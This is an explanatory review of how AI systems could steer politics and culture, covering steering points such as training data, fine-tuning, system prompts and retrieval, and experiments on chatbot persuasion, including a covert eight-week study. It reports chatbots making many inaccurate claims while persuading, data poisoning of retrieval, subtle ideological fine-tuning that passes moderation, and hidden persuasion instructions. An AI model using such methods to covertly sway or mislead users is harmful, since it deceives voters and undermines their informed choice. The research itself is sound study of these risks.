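# How advanced AI could influence politics and culture, and who would steer it

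## What counts as AI influence, and where it can be steered

Artificial intelligence (AI) influences politics and culture when an AI system's output or actions change how people vote, what a government decides, what art people make and hear, or what behaviour they treat as normal. Many of the systems that matter here are large language models, which developers train first to predict text, using an enormous collection of it, and then to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Recommender systems, an older kind of AI, choose what appears in a social media feed or a playlist. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that around 13% of eligible voters in the UK may have used a chatbot to inform their choice at an election.

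In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues sort the possible effects into three kinds. Epistemic effects concern citizens' ability to make informed choices, material effects concern how elections and government operate, and foundational effects concern the principles democracy rests on, such as accountability. Each kind can help or harm democracy. For example, a model that misinforms one voter may give another a fair summary of a policy she had never understood.

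That scheme does not specify how the influence travels or who directs it. A channel is a route by which an AI system's output or action reaches a political decision, a work of art or a social norm. Steering is deliberately setting the direction of an AI system's influence, by any method. An AI system can have influence without anyone steering it. If millions of people let the same program polish their letters, and the letters begin to sound alike, the program has changed how people write even though nobody chose that result.

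### Tools and agents

When a candidate's speechwriter asks a chatbot for a draft, keeps two paragraphs and rewrites the rest, the chatbot is an assistive tool, an AI system that produces output for a person who then decides what to do with it. If the campaign connects the same model to a phone number and lets it answer voters' texts overnight, it becomes an acting agent, a system that takes steps affecting others, such as sending messages or making decisions, without a person approving each one. The campaign picked the goal in both cases, but in the second nobody reads the messages before they reach voters, and a mistake made overnight continues until somebody wakes up and switches the bot off.

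Many arrangements fall between these. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade them by the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the AI for help; a collaborator shares the planning and can take over at any moment; a consultant gives direction while the AI plans and does the work; an approver signs off; an observer watches. The campaign could place its texting bot almost anywhere on this range. If a staff member reads every reply before it is sent, the bot is hardly more than a drafting tool. If staff check only the replies about abortion, say, the bot acts alone most of the time.

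Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable system ask before every action or let a simple one run unattended, so a model's name is a poor guide to whether it is a tool or an agent. Requiring human approval can also add little human control, because a volunteer who clicks "send" on six hundred replies an hour has little time to judge each one. The voter's only control is to stop replying.

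### Six control points

An answer from a chatbot passes through several hands before anyone reads it, and a political or cultural leaning can enter at each stage.

| Control point | Who holds it | Cost of a change | Speed | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer; indirectly, anyone who publishes in bulk | High, since it takes a new model | Months | Outsiders, only if the developer releases the text |
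| Post-training | The developer; often its customers too | Low for a small change | Hours to weeks | Outsiders, only by testing the answers |
| System prompt | The developer, then the company that builds a product on the model | Almost nothing | Minutes | Usually only the company that wrote it |
| Retrieval | Whoever runs the search; indirectly, whoever publishes pages | Low to moderate | Days | Readers who check the cited sources |
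| Platform | The company that runs the feed, shop or playlist | Low for the owner | Hours to weeks | Mostly the owner |
| User's request | The user | Nothing | At once | The user, but not a later reader of the text |

The first place AI influence can be steered is the training text. Ceron and colleagues sampled the publicly released training text of three models and used other language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the documents in the main training collections were labelled as leaning either way. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by at least 1.66 to 1 and, in one used for later training, by more than 6 to 1. The labelling method missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents when checked against human judgements, so the true imbalance is probably no smaller. Across eight policy issues,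 the stances in the text and the stances of the models correlated at 0.88, which is very high, though a correlation over eight issues cannot prove that one caused the other.

A skew like that can arise without anyone planning it, but some people do try to create one. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes how one developer built a multilingual model, reports that a Russian network of websites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood the training text of future models rather than to win human readers. The developer filters out such material, and that is also a decision about what the model learns.

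Post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text, shapes how the model behaves and answers. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven models before and after this stage. All were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. The study asked the models which side had acted more justifiably in clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft. Before post-training, Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed no preference distinguishable from neutrality. Afterwards it favoured China at odds of roughly 18 to 1. Six of the seven models moved towards their maker's country or region, but that count could be due to chance, and only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side.

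This appears to conflict with Ceron and colleagues' finding that most models already had political stances before post-training. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because one team asked about conflicts between states and the other about domestic policy. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that their forced-choice test may miss a leaning that a model has before post-training. Pre-training and post-training can probably both give a model a slant, but it is easier to do so deliberately in post-training.

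*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) shows how easily a model's politics can be shifted. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1, giving it a small extra dose of post-training, on 200 economics questions with defensible, right-leaning answers. The set passed OpenAI's moderation check. The model's answers then moved right on criminal justice and the environment as well, and a left-leaning set moved them left. A set of 100 questions about music had a larger effect on one measure, though its answers favored country songs and never mentioned parties, politicians or policies. On prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, the extremity of the model's answers rose from 0.09 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of those prompts were leading, so the figure does not describe ordinary conversation. Scores on a standard mathematics test barely changed across the experiments,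 so a company that checked only whether its model still worked would have noticed nothing. This kind of training can also be done with little hardware. The experiments in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) ran on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Steering a model through its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives it before the user's first message, takes even fewer resources. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a hierarchy in which the developer's rules outrank those of the company that builds a product, which in turn outrank the user's. Most developers keep their prompts confidential and can rewrite them at short notice. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that companies further down the hierarchy can only add to the developer's text. Outsiders cannot verify which prompts are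 in use. According to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), disclosure varies so much between companies that online communities use trickery to extract prompts and collect the leaks. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok is the best-known case of an owner using the system prompt to steer a model.

Developers' rules on system prompts differ. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That commitment does not cover what other companies build on its models. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions on Anthropic's own platforms, but *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lets operators turn off balanced treatment of controversial topics, for instance in an app for debate practice. Operators may also keep their prompts secret, though Claude should then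 admit that a secret prompt exists. Even when a prompt is published, it is good evidence of what its writer wanted but weaker evidence of how the model behaves. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about whether such instructions work reliably.

People with no access to a model can still influence its answers through retrieval, in which the model looks up outside sources while responding. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants, collected during the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. The assistants did not necessarily endorse the sources they cited. The share of answers with such sources did not rise as the vote approached, which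 suggests that they came from the way search ordinarily works rather than from a campaign timed for the election. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) explains one way this happens. When mainstream outlets have written nothing on a subject, the search returns whatever does exist, which may be a site built for disinformation.

Then a platform decides who sees the result. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) notes that companies usually tune recommender systems to hold users' attention for profit, which tends to favour emotional and moralising material. Writers and musicians notice what gets distributed and make more of it. The owner of a feed can therefore shape the influence of AI-made work without changing the AI that made it.

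The user comes last on this list but has more power than the rest of it might suggest. Summerfield and colleagues report that models readily adopt Republican or Democratic opinions when a user asks them to play such a character, and *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) also lists assigned characters and fine-tuning as ways to shift a model's position. OpenAI wants its models to depart from objectivity only when explicitly instructed, so that users know when they have asked for a slant. But users can also cause one by accident, through the language they write in. The French model Mistral disfavoured France when Bladon and Bent asked their questions in English and mildly favoured it when they asked in French, though the size of the shift is doubtful because the model rarely answered in the required form in English.

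Several layers shape every answer a chatbot gives, so testing the finished chatbot can reveal a slant without showing who introduced it.

### Persuasion and culture

Persuasion changes what a person thinks about a particular question, and researchers can measure it by asking that person. Culture works on a larger scale. Brinkmann and colleagues define it as information that people acquire from others and that can affect their behaviour. They describe cultural change as an evolutionary process with variation, transmission and selection. Variation is the supply of different songs, phrases, customs or techniques, transmission passes them from one person to another, and selection makes some common while others die out.

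AI can add variation to culture and take part in its transmission. It adds variation when an image generator combines an armchair with an avocado, or when AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, plays a move that it estimated a human would choose once in 10,000 games. The quality of professional players' decisions hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, but it rose abruptly after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players also began to make moves that neither earlier humans nor the program had made. AI takes part in transmission when a student learns from a chatbot instead of a teacher, or when a program edits her prose and passes on the habits of its training text. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) tested transmission in the laboratory with chains of five generations. In some chains, three of the eight members of the first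 generation were machines. Their strategies persisted in later generations, which had no machines, when the strategies were hard for people to discover but easy to learn.

Recommender systems add no new works, but they help select which ones survive. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) observes that people also select among AI systems, and that their preferences shape the next ones.

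AI can influence culture without changing anyone's mind. A common worry is homogenisation, a fall in the variety of what different people write, say or make, which could happen even if every individual piece of writing got better. Homogenisation is harder to prove than persuasion. Go has a clear date for AI's arrival and a century of recorded games, but most of culture has no such record, and once nearly everyone uses the same tools, no unaffected group is left for comparison.

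### How to read an effect

Experiments on persuasion usually show a message to a randomly chosen group and compare its answers with a control group's. An effect in percentage points (pp) is the difference between the two groups, either on a scale from 0 to 100 or in the share of people who do something. If support for a policy averages 50 in the control group and 53 in the treated group, the effect is 3 pp. That could mean everybody moved by 3 points or one person in ten moved by 30. Percentage points also differ from percent. A rise from 40% to 44% of voters is 4 points, but a 10% increase in the number of voters. Papers often blur this distinction. Summerfield and colleagues report that messages from GPT-3, a 2020 model, raised support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by "about 2-4%", which most naturally means points.

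An effect in standard deviations (SD) is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of answers, which makes results on different scales comparable. If answers typically lie about 25 points from the average, a 3-point shift is 0.12 SD. If answers also follow a bell curve, that shift moves the average person from the middle of the control group to about the 55th percentile. Where people agree more and the spread is only 10 points, the same shift is 0.3 SD and moves the average person to about the 62nd percentile.

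Neither number measures exposure, meaning whether and how often a persuasive message reaches a person. An effect of 3 pp on the 5% of voters who talk with a bot is 0.15 pp across the electorate, and less if some have changed back by polling day.

### Two fears

One fear is that a few people will steer everyone else. This is plausible because a handful of companies hold several of the control points and can change some of them in minutes, without outsiders seeing. But a change would have this effect only if it survived the layers below it, reached a large audience and influenced that audience as intended, and each of these steps needs its own evidence.

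The other fear is that nobody will steer AI's influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that culture has stayed roughly compatible with human interests because it needed humans to spread it, and that AI could weaken that dependence. The sign of this would be a consistent shift that no one chose and no one can reverse.

Both fears can be partly right about the same system. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own hiring or finance advice controls one of the points where the model can be steered, and if Graham and colleagues are right, it may shift the model's politics without knowing it.

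## What one persuasive conversation with a chatbot can do

In five large studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how far a single conversation with a chatbot can change what people think or do. In each, people chatted with a language model instructed to persuade them. Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, led three of the five.

### The largest experiments

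*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, chatted with a model and then rated their agreement again. The 707 issues included housing, immigration and public-sector pay. The researchers randomly chose which of 19 models each person talked to, which of eight persuasion strategies the system prompt told the model to use, and whether the model had any information about the person. Participants were paid even if they left after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

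On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points towards the side the model argued for, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with that side at the start.

Part of this effect came from the back-and-forth. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model instead of talking to it. The conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5, or 41% and 52% more persuasive. The message alone still had around two-thirds of the conversation's effect.

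In these experiments the chatbot could act only by talking, and the researchers chose which side it argued for.

### Size, training and instructions

If bigger models persuade better, the advantage goes to whoever can afford the most computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that they do. Each tenfold increase in the computation behind a model added 1.59 percentage points to its persuasive effect. The increase was 1.83 points among the open-weight models, which the team had all tuned for conversation in the same way.

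Among commercial models, whose developers use different and undisclosed post-training, size hardly seemed to matter. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.76 pp, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51 pp) or xAI's Grok 3 (9.05 pp), although both are much larger by outside estimates. It was also 3.50 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison. The two versions were about the same size, so the difference presumably came from post-training. The team's curve predicts a smaller gain, 3.19 pp, from a hundred times more computation. The experiment cannot show whether OpenAI meant to make the newer version more persuasive.

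The researchers then tried to produce such a gain deliberately through persuasion post-training, which trains a model specifically to be more persuasive. One method was to fine-tune models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations and records of how each participant's opinion had changed, until it could predict from an unfinished conversation how far the person's opinion would move. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. This method left the persuading model itself unchanged.

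Reward modelling added 2.32 percentage points to the persuasive effect of Meta's open-weight Llama models, but only about 0.63 points to that of commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is because commercial models' replies vary less, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

Changing the system prompt did about as much and needed no training. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 pp, and an information prompt, which asked for plenty of facts and evidence, raised that to 10.60 pp. Two techniques well regarded among human campaigners did worse than the basic instruction to persuade: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which encourages people to talk about their views before offering any argument.

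Personal information about the listener made the models only slightly more persuasive. The team gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in other conditions also gave them nine details such as age, education and party. Personalisation added 0.43 pp on average and never more than 1 pp. Much of the worry about AI in politics has concerned messages tailored to each voter, and this result should reduce it somewhat. But it may not apply to every format. In a conversation, any model can adapt to what the person types, so a profile probably adds less than it would in an advertisement or a letter.

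### Facts, accurate and inaccurate

The information prompt seems to have worked by raising information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Across the eight strategies Hackenburg and colleagues compared, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions tested, and for 75% among commercial models.

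Many of the claims were wrong. The team checked 466,769 of them using a version of GPT-4o with web search, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to be lower where the chatbots were more persuasive. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. Reward modelling lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by about 2 points. In the 500 conversations that the team's analysis identified as having the most persuasive combination of settings, the effect reached 15.9 pp (26.5 pp among people who had disagreed at first), and almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

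The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But a second analysis had a similar result: among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, explained the inaccuracy in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. He said that a bot pushed to keep producing evidence eventually runs out of accurate material and starts making claims up.

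### Debaters and canvassers

An effect of 10 percentage points is hard to judge without knowing how large an effect a skilled person could have in the same chat window. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several groups of human persuaders. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. All the models used the information prompt, and the conversations covered ten UK policy questions.

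| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect of the humans (pp) | Lead of the AI (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 of the best from a tournament of 1,154 Prolific workers | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues; 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
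| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, four were world champions, and a £1,000 prize for the best performer gave them a reason to try hard. For the second attempt, the researchers built them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 pp, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

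No individual human did better than the AI's average. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 percentage points, against 13.9 for the AI. Of the participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

The AI also wrote much faster than the debaters, who took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. The researchers therefore ran a version in which the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 pp and a margin of error of less than 2 pp either way. The number of claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, while their ratings of how well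 it understood them fell only about half as much.

The AI fits far more argument into the time available, but message for message it does not seem to argue better than a good debater. Its lead is therefore partly a product of the chat format. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to stop the humans from using AI text, and the humans could not type while they waited for an answer. A campaign worker with prepared replies could answer faster, though perhaps not fast enough to catch up. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text between strangers, and they acknowledge that the AI's lead may not hold in speech or against persuaders whom the listener already knows and trusts.

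The slowed-down version changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so it cannot show which of them matters. Other evidence in the study points to the number of claims, which accounted for 89% of the variation in effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that false claims also helped persuade people.

Two outside scholars commented on the earlier experiments in Scientific American. Ethan Porter, who studies data and democracy at George Washington University, found it reassuring that people accept evidence against their existing beliefs. Adina Roskies, a philosopher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, agreed but warned that apparent facts persuade people whether or not they are accurate. The contest with the debaters supports her warning. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied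 or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false, and false claims were as strongly associated with feeling that they had learned a lot as true claims were.

### Differences between models

More facts do not make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments in the US with 19,145 participants. The topics were a $15 federal minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, and the main measure was the share of people who took the chatbot's side afterwards. The first experiment used the information prompt from Hackenburg's team word for word and found no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. In the second, the information prompt appeared to make Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 slightly more persuasive,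 but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, had shown a similar drop in the first experiment.

To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive techniques, and a research assistant checked a sample of the ratings. The use of sources and numbers had no detectable relationship with changes of opinion. Suggestions for action, such as calling a state representative that week, had the strongest relationship, and GPT-5 made many of them when given the plain prompt. But a chatbot may well make such suggestions mainly to people who already sound convinced, in which case they would be a result of persuasion rather than its cause. Challenging or rebutting what the person had said was associated with smaller shifts, but cause and effect are unclear here too, since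 people who resist give a chatbot more to rebut.

There is still good evidence that information density helps a chatbot persuade. The strongest evidence is that the AI lost its lead when it had to slow down. But density appears to be only one of several ways to persuade, and a prompt that demands it can make a particular model do less of something it does better. Anyone who wants the most persuasive chatbot would have to test prompts on the exact model in use.

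The models also differed in how persuasive they were. Averaged across both issues and both sides, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support for its position by 18.7 pp, GPT-5 by 15.6 pp, Google's Gemini 3 by 14.7 pp and Grok 4 by 11.8 pp. The uncertainty around these averages is wide, but Claude models came first and Grok models last, or close to it, in most comparisons. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the ranking matters less than how much models of similar general ability can differ.

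Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with advertising. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 pp and a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5 pp. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 pp and 5.9 pp, though the 5.9 pp comes from an earlier study and was adjusted for differences between the participants. But the conversations lasted about seven exchanges, with more than 600 words from the chatbot, while the clips lasted only 30 to 60 seconds. People can also see an advertisement without doing anything, whereas they have to be willing to type to a chatbot.

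In the first experiment, every chatbot argued for the side it had been given. In the second, the only exception was one conversation in which Claude set out both sides. The developers could have trained their models to decline one-sided political persuasion, but in 2025, at least under these researchers' prompts, the models generally did as the operator asked.

### Choosing a candidate

A view on tuition fees may be easier to change than a preference for a president. *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, December 2025) tested whether a chatbot could change the latter. According to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), 2,306 US citizens said before the 2024 election how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. They knew the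 chatbot would try to persuade them.

Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The larger shift is about four times the effect earlier experiments found for advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Chen and colleagues object that such comparisons are loose, because the advertisements were shown to different people under different conditions. When Lin's team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 national elections, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Rand said that roughly one person in 25 in the US and one in ten in Canada and Poland changed their voting intentions, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters,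 Studies Find*.

The Canadian and Polish results show that effects in national elections are not always small. The American effect was plausibly smaller because most voters had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris. Consistent with this explanation, the largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, which voters had probably heard much less about. Scientific American also reports that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. If that holds generally, chatbots would have more influence over local contests and obscure referendums than over the elections people worry about most.

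Facts mattered in these experiments too, as the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. Chen and colleagues point out that this restriction may make a model worse at conversation in general, so facts may have contributed less than the drop suggests.

In all three countries, the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those for left-leaning ones, even though their instructions were to stick to facts. In a Nature commentary on the paper, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai see this as a sign of imbalances in the models' knowledge. Two campaigns could therefore use the same model with matching prompts and still mislead voters to different degrees, without anyone planning it.

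### Persuasion and mobilisation

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes what people think, from mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to vote, give money or turn up. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot that is good at persuading people is also good at mobilising them.

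Two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK used eight real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A model chatted with participants for about seven minutes, with instructions to get them to sign a petition without revealing that aim. To count as signatories, participants had to open the petition page, enter a name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and click the button. The control group chatted about a neutral subject and got the same opportunity to sign.

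The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Effects on opinion were modest by comparison. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations. Many participants evidently signed without changing their minds much. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the petition, while the opinion effects came mainly from people who had not supported it beforehand.

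The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Prompting the model to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at winning signatures, with a gain of 16.2 percentage points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act produced a gain of 21.2 points. A combined prompt, which let the model choose freely among all the techniques, produced the largest gain in signatures, 23.7 points. Opinions moved more under strategies where participants said they had learned more, but signing showed no such relationship.

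Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation across conditions between effects on opinion and effects on signing. That result alone is fairly weak evidence, because they compared only 15 conditions in the first experiment and eight in the second, and every strategy in the second produced a similar number of signatures. They could have missed a moderate correlation. The information prompt's poor performance is better evidence, and it means that research on opinions doesn't reliably show which chatbots would be best at getting people to act.

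A chatbot can also prompt people to give money. In the last part of the contest with human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a UK firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves in practice, because such facts had prompted more action than facts about the issue.

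Signing a petition takes a minute, and the participants had owned the £1 for less than an hour. None of the five studies observed anyone voting. Still, a campaign using a chatbot might do better to aim it at its own lukewarm supporters than at its opponents. Most experiments on AI persuasion would not detect this because they measure only opinions.

### How long the effect lasts

In the first of the large UK experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. About a third of the effect on US voters also lasted a month, according to News Central TV.

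The longest follow-up so far comes from the contest with the debaters. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from more than 5 pp to 1.5 pp. Its effect had not faded faster than the humans', as it might have if a flood of claims had only briefly overwhelmed people. In the charity experiment, participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

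Timing therefore matters a great deal to a campaign. A conversation in the last week before an election would keep much of its effect until polling day, while one in the spring before an autumn vote would keep little. Further conversations might help, but nobody has yet established whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. A signature or a donation, however, still counts after the feeling behind it has gone.

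### Who gains

People outside the large AI developers can also build persuasive chatbots. Reward modelling raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 pp to 9 pp. This matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone who downloads such a model can also remove any limits its developer placed on political use. A party, a foreign government or a small group of activists could therefore have a chatbot about as persuasive as a leading commercial product from the year before.

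The method needs more than a small model, though. The scorer that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. It had learned from 56,283 conversations, each with a measured change of opinion. Such records are scarce and expensive, and may turn out to be harder to get than the model. The AI Security Institute does not allow researchers to share its transcripts, partly because other people could use them to train persuasive models. A company whose chatbot has millions of users could collect similar records, and so could a campaign that already uses AI to text voters and then polls them.

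Leading models have also improved since then. The AI's 13.9 pp against the debaters is well above the small model's 9 pp, although the issues and prompts differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if persuasion depends on access to the best systems, it will favour those who can pay for them. Even if every campaign had equal access, developers could still decide which positions their models will argue for. But the same tools could help a small charity that cannot afford the £140 an hour that the researchers paid their canvassers.

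All of this assumes that people will have the conversation. Hackenburg's teams state in each of their three papers that they paid participants to talk with the AI, and that such long exchanges may be hard to get elsewhere. People who sign up for paid surveys have set aside the time and expect to read what is on the screen. Voters can delete an unwanted message, and someone who opens a chatbot for help with a recipe may not want to discuss welfare policy. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 SD, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion during ordinary use had little effect.

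## Eight weeks of hidden persuasion in an everyday chatbot

Many voters use a chatbot for recipes, job applications and travel plans, though few go to one for an argument. The company that runs the chatbot could tell it to slip politics into those everyday conversations. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested how well that would work in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026. They built an assistant, recruited thousands of people to use it, and secretly instructed some copies to argue against the user's view on one policy.

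### The assistant and its instruction

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them enrolled. The assistant could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, unless the user switched to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. For the first four weeks, participants did small paid tasks with it, such as planning trips and checking political claims, to get used to it before anything changed.

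The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for eight weeks. In the hidden-persuasion group (1,422 people), the assistant had the secret instruction. The control group (1,106) used an ordinary version. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, but ended with one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, much as in the survey experiments. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

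The policy was universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every person without conditions. American politicians rarely discuss it, so few people have firm views on it, and it has supporters in both parties. It also comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money and automation. AI companies have a plausible interest in it too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that has studied guaranteed income as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

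The secret instruction in the system prompt told the assistant to wait until a conversation touched on a subject like taxes or poverty, explain what UBI is, and add one or two sentences for or against it "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". The assistant could do this only once per conversation and had to leave UBI out if no opening came. A second model deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention looked forced. The assistant was an assistive tool for users' own tasks, but on UBI it was closer to an agent acting for its operator, because it chose when to bring up the subject and nobody approved the message.

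### Results

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Views on UBI, three questions combined | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Feeling that the assistant was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Feeling that it was biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

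The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. If answers follow a bell curve, the hidden campaign moved the average person from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 51st, and the single open conversation moved the average person to about the 64th.

The hidden effect is only just distinguishable from zero. It passed the usual threshold for statistical significance because the researchers had committed in advance to testing for movement in only one direction. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no detectable effect in any week and no sign of one building up. The researchers calculated the yes-or-no figures after the fact, counting neutral answers as votes against the $1,500 payment, whichever side the assistant had argued for.

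The models could persuade people about UBI. In a separate test before the launch, one direct conversation moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude.

### Reach and strength

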